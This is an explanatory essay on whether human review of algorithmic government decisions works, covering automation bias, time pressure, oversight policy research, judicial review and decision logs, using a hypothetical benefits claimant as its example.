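Whether the officer had time to read the file affects who should answer for the error and how to prevent the next one. If an officer has half an hour for Lind's file and doesn't open it, training or a better screen might help. If managers allow 20 seconds, they have decided in advance that officers will follow the score, and calling the result automation bias would blame the officer for the managers' choice. The laboratory experiments on workload support this, since people checked far less when they had other work to do.

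Time pressure and over-reliance can occur together. Managers may set a pace of 20 seconds per case because they over-rely on the software themselves. An officer who had time to question a few doubtful cases a day but questioned none could also share the responsibility. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need to know how much time the organisation allowed for each case and whether staff who took longer faced any consequences.

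### Do oversight rules protect flawed software?

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can therefore make a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

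Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide test evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. For Lind's agency, the test would mean giving officers a set of old claims with known outcomes, including some with wrong scores, and counting how many of the wrong scores they caught.

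The first part of Green's argument is too sweeping, because hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were mistakenly low. But their success depended on the setting, which strengthens the proposal. An agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well, so it should test them.

Researchers at the European Commission ran one of the larger tests of whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Participants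 earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the decision-makers chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The decision-makers knew which AI they had, and the researchers had warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade.

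Decision-makers followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead of men, and against Italians. Their own preferences influenced their decisions about equally with or without AI.

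Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because they often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, decision-makers chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, yet it still shifted their choices towards the AI's own biases.

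This counts against the expectation that a person in the loop will remove discrimination by default. It is weaker evidence about reviewers with a specific duty to look for it. Participants earned money for picking high performers, and the generic AI fitted the applicants' results better than the fair one did (92% accurate against 85%), though the researchers had no separate data on which to test this. Participants also saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used, and had no letter or interview that might have shown where it was wrong.

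In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions turned out, neither of which an instruction to "exercise oversight" provides.

### Taking the decision to court

If the rules on oversight don't protect Lind, the ordinary law on official decisions might. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, by the British public lawyers Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), considers whether courts could overturn decisions by officials who relied too much on software. When it was published, courts hadn't applied the existing principles in this way, but several seem to fit.

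An official must take account of relevant considerations, and a decision that ignores the manager's letter may fail to do so. An official must also find out enough about the facts, so suspending the payment without opening the file could breach the duty of inquiry. An official with discretion must actually use it, and one who reads the letter but always follows the score may have "fettered" that discretion, the legal term for giving it up in advance. Failing to inquire and fettering discretion roughly match the weak and strong forms of automation bias, respectively.

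Lind's best argument is probably the first, because she knows that the letter exists and can see that the decision doesn't mention it. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a court could decide such a case without asking whether automation bias caused the omission.

It would be much harder to show that a whole office had stopped exercising judgement. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that sorts cases by risk, where officials refuse everyone flagged as high-risk. Officials will rarely admit that they just follow the computer, so the evidence would have to come from data on their decisions. Often the government hasn't collected that data in enough detail, or hasn't published it.

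Even with good data, the court could misread a high agreement rate. In the earlier calculation, an officer who weighed every file perfectly overruled the software on only 32 of 1,000 claims. An agreement rate of 97% could therefore come from excellent reviewers with good software or from officers who never open a file. The court would learn more from claims where the file contained a document that clearly contradicted the score. If officers followed the score in nearly all of those too, they probably weren't using the files.

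### What a log can prove

Software can record which documents an officer opened, in what order, how long each page was on the screen, and whether the officer saw the score first. This log is much better evidence that someone didn't read the record than that they did. If Lind's 80-page file was open for 40 seconds, nobody read it. If 50 decisions have almost the same timestamp, as they would have had at Cigna, nobody considered them one by one.

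Long viewing times prove much less. Some students in the spacecraft experiment opened every reading they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis. An officer can also scroll through a file without paying attention, and has more reason to do so if the agency punishes short viewing times. The log needs to be paired with a written reason that refers to a document, such as "the letter says the March payment was holiday pay, but the payroll code is for hours worked". An officer can't easily write that without having read both the letter and the payroll record.

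The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but these won't necessarily show whether a reviewer looked at the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, remote biometric identification systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and which two people verified the result. They don't have to record whether either person looked at the photographs. For other high-risk systems, the article requires more general logging of events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the same delayed starting dates for logging as for the oversight rules.

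An agency that wanted useful logs would have to go beyond this minimum. It could record which pages officers opened before each decision, keep the data until the time for appeals had passed, and compare total viewing time with the number of cases it assigned. If each officer had 60 files to review in a seven-hour day, they could spend at most seven minutes on each. If a typical file took 25 minutes to read, a manager would know that the problem was the caseload.

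Lind may be able to get part of the log herself. In *Pankki S*, a Finnish case from June 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to know when and why an organisation's staff consulted their personal data, though usually not which employees did so. If the agency's answer showed that nobody opened her file between the day the software produced the 87 and the day the payments stopped, she would have strong evidence that no review took place.
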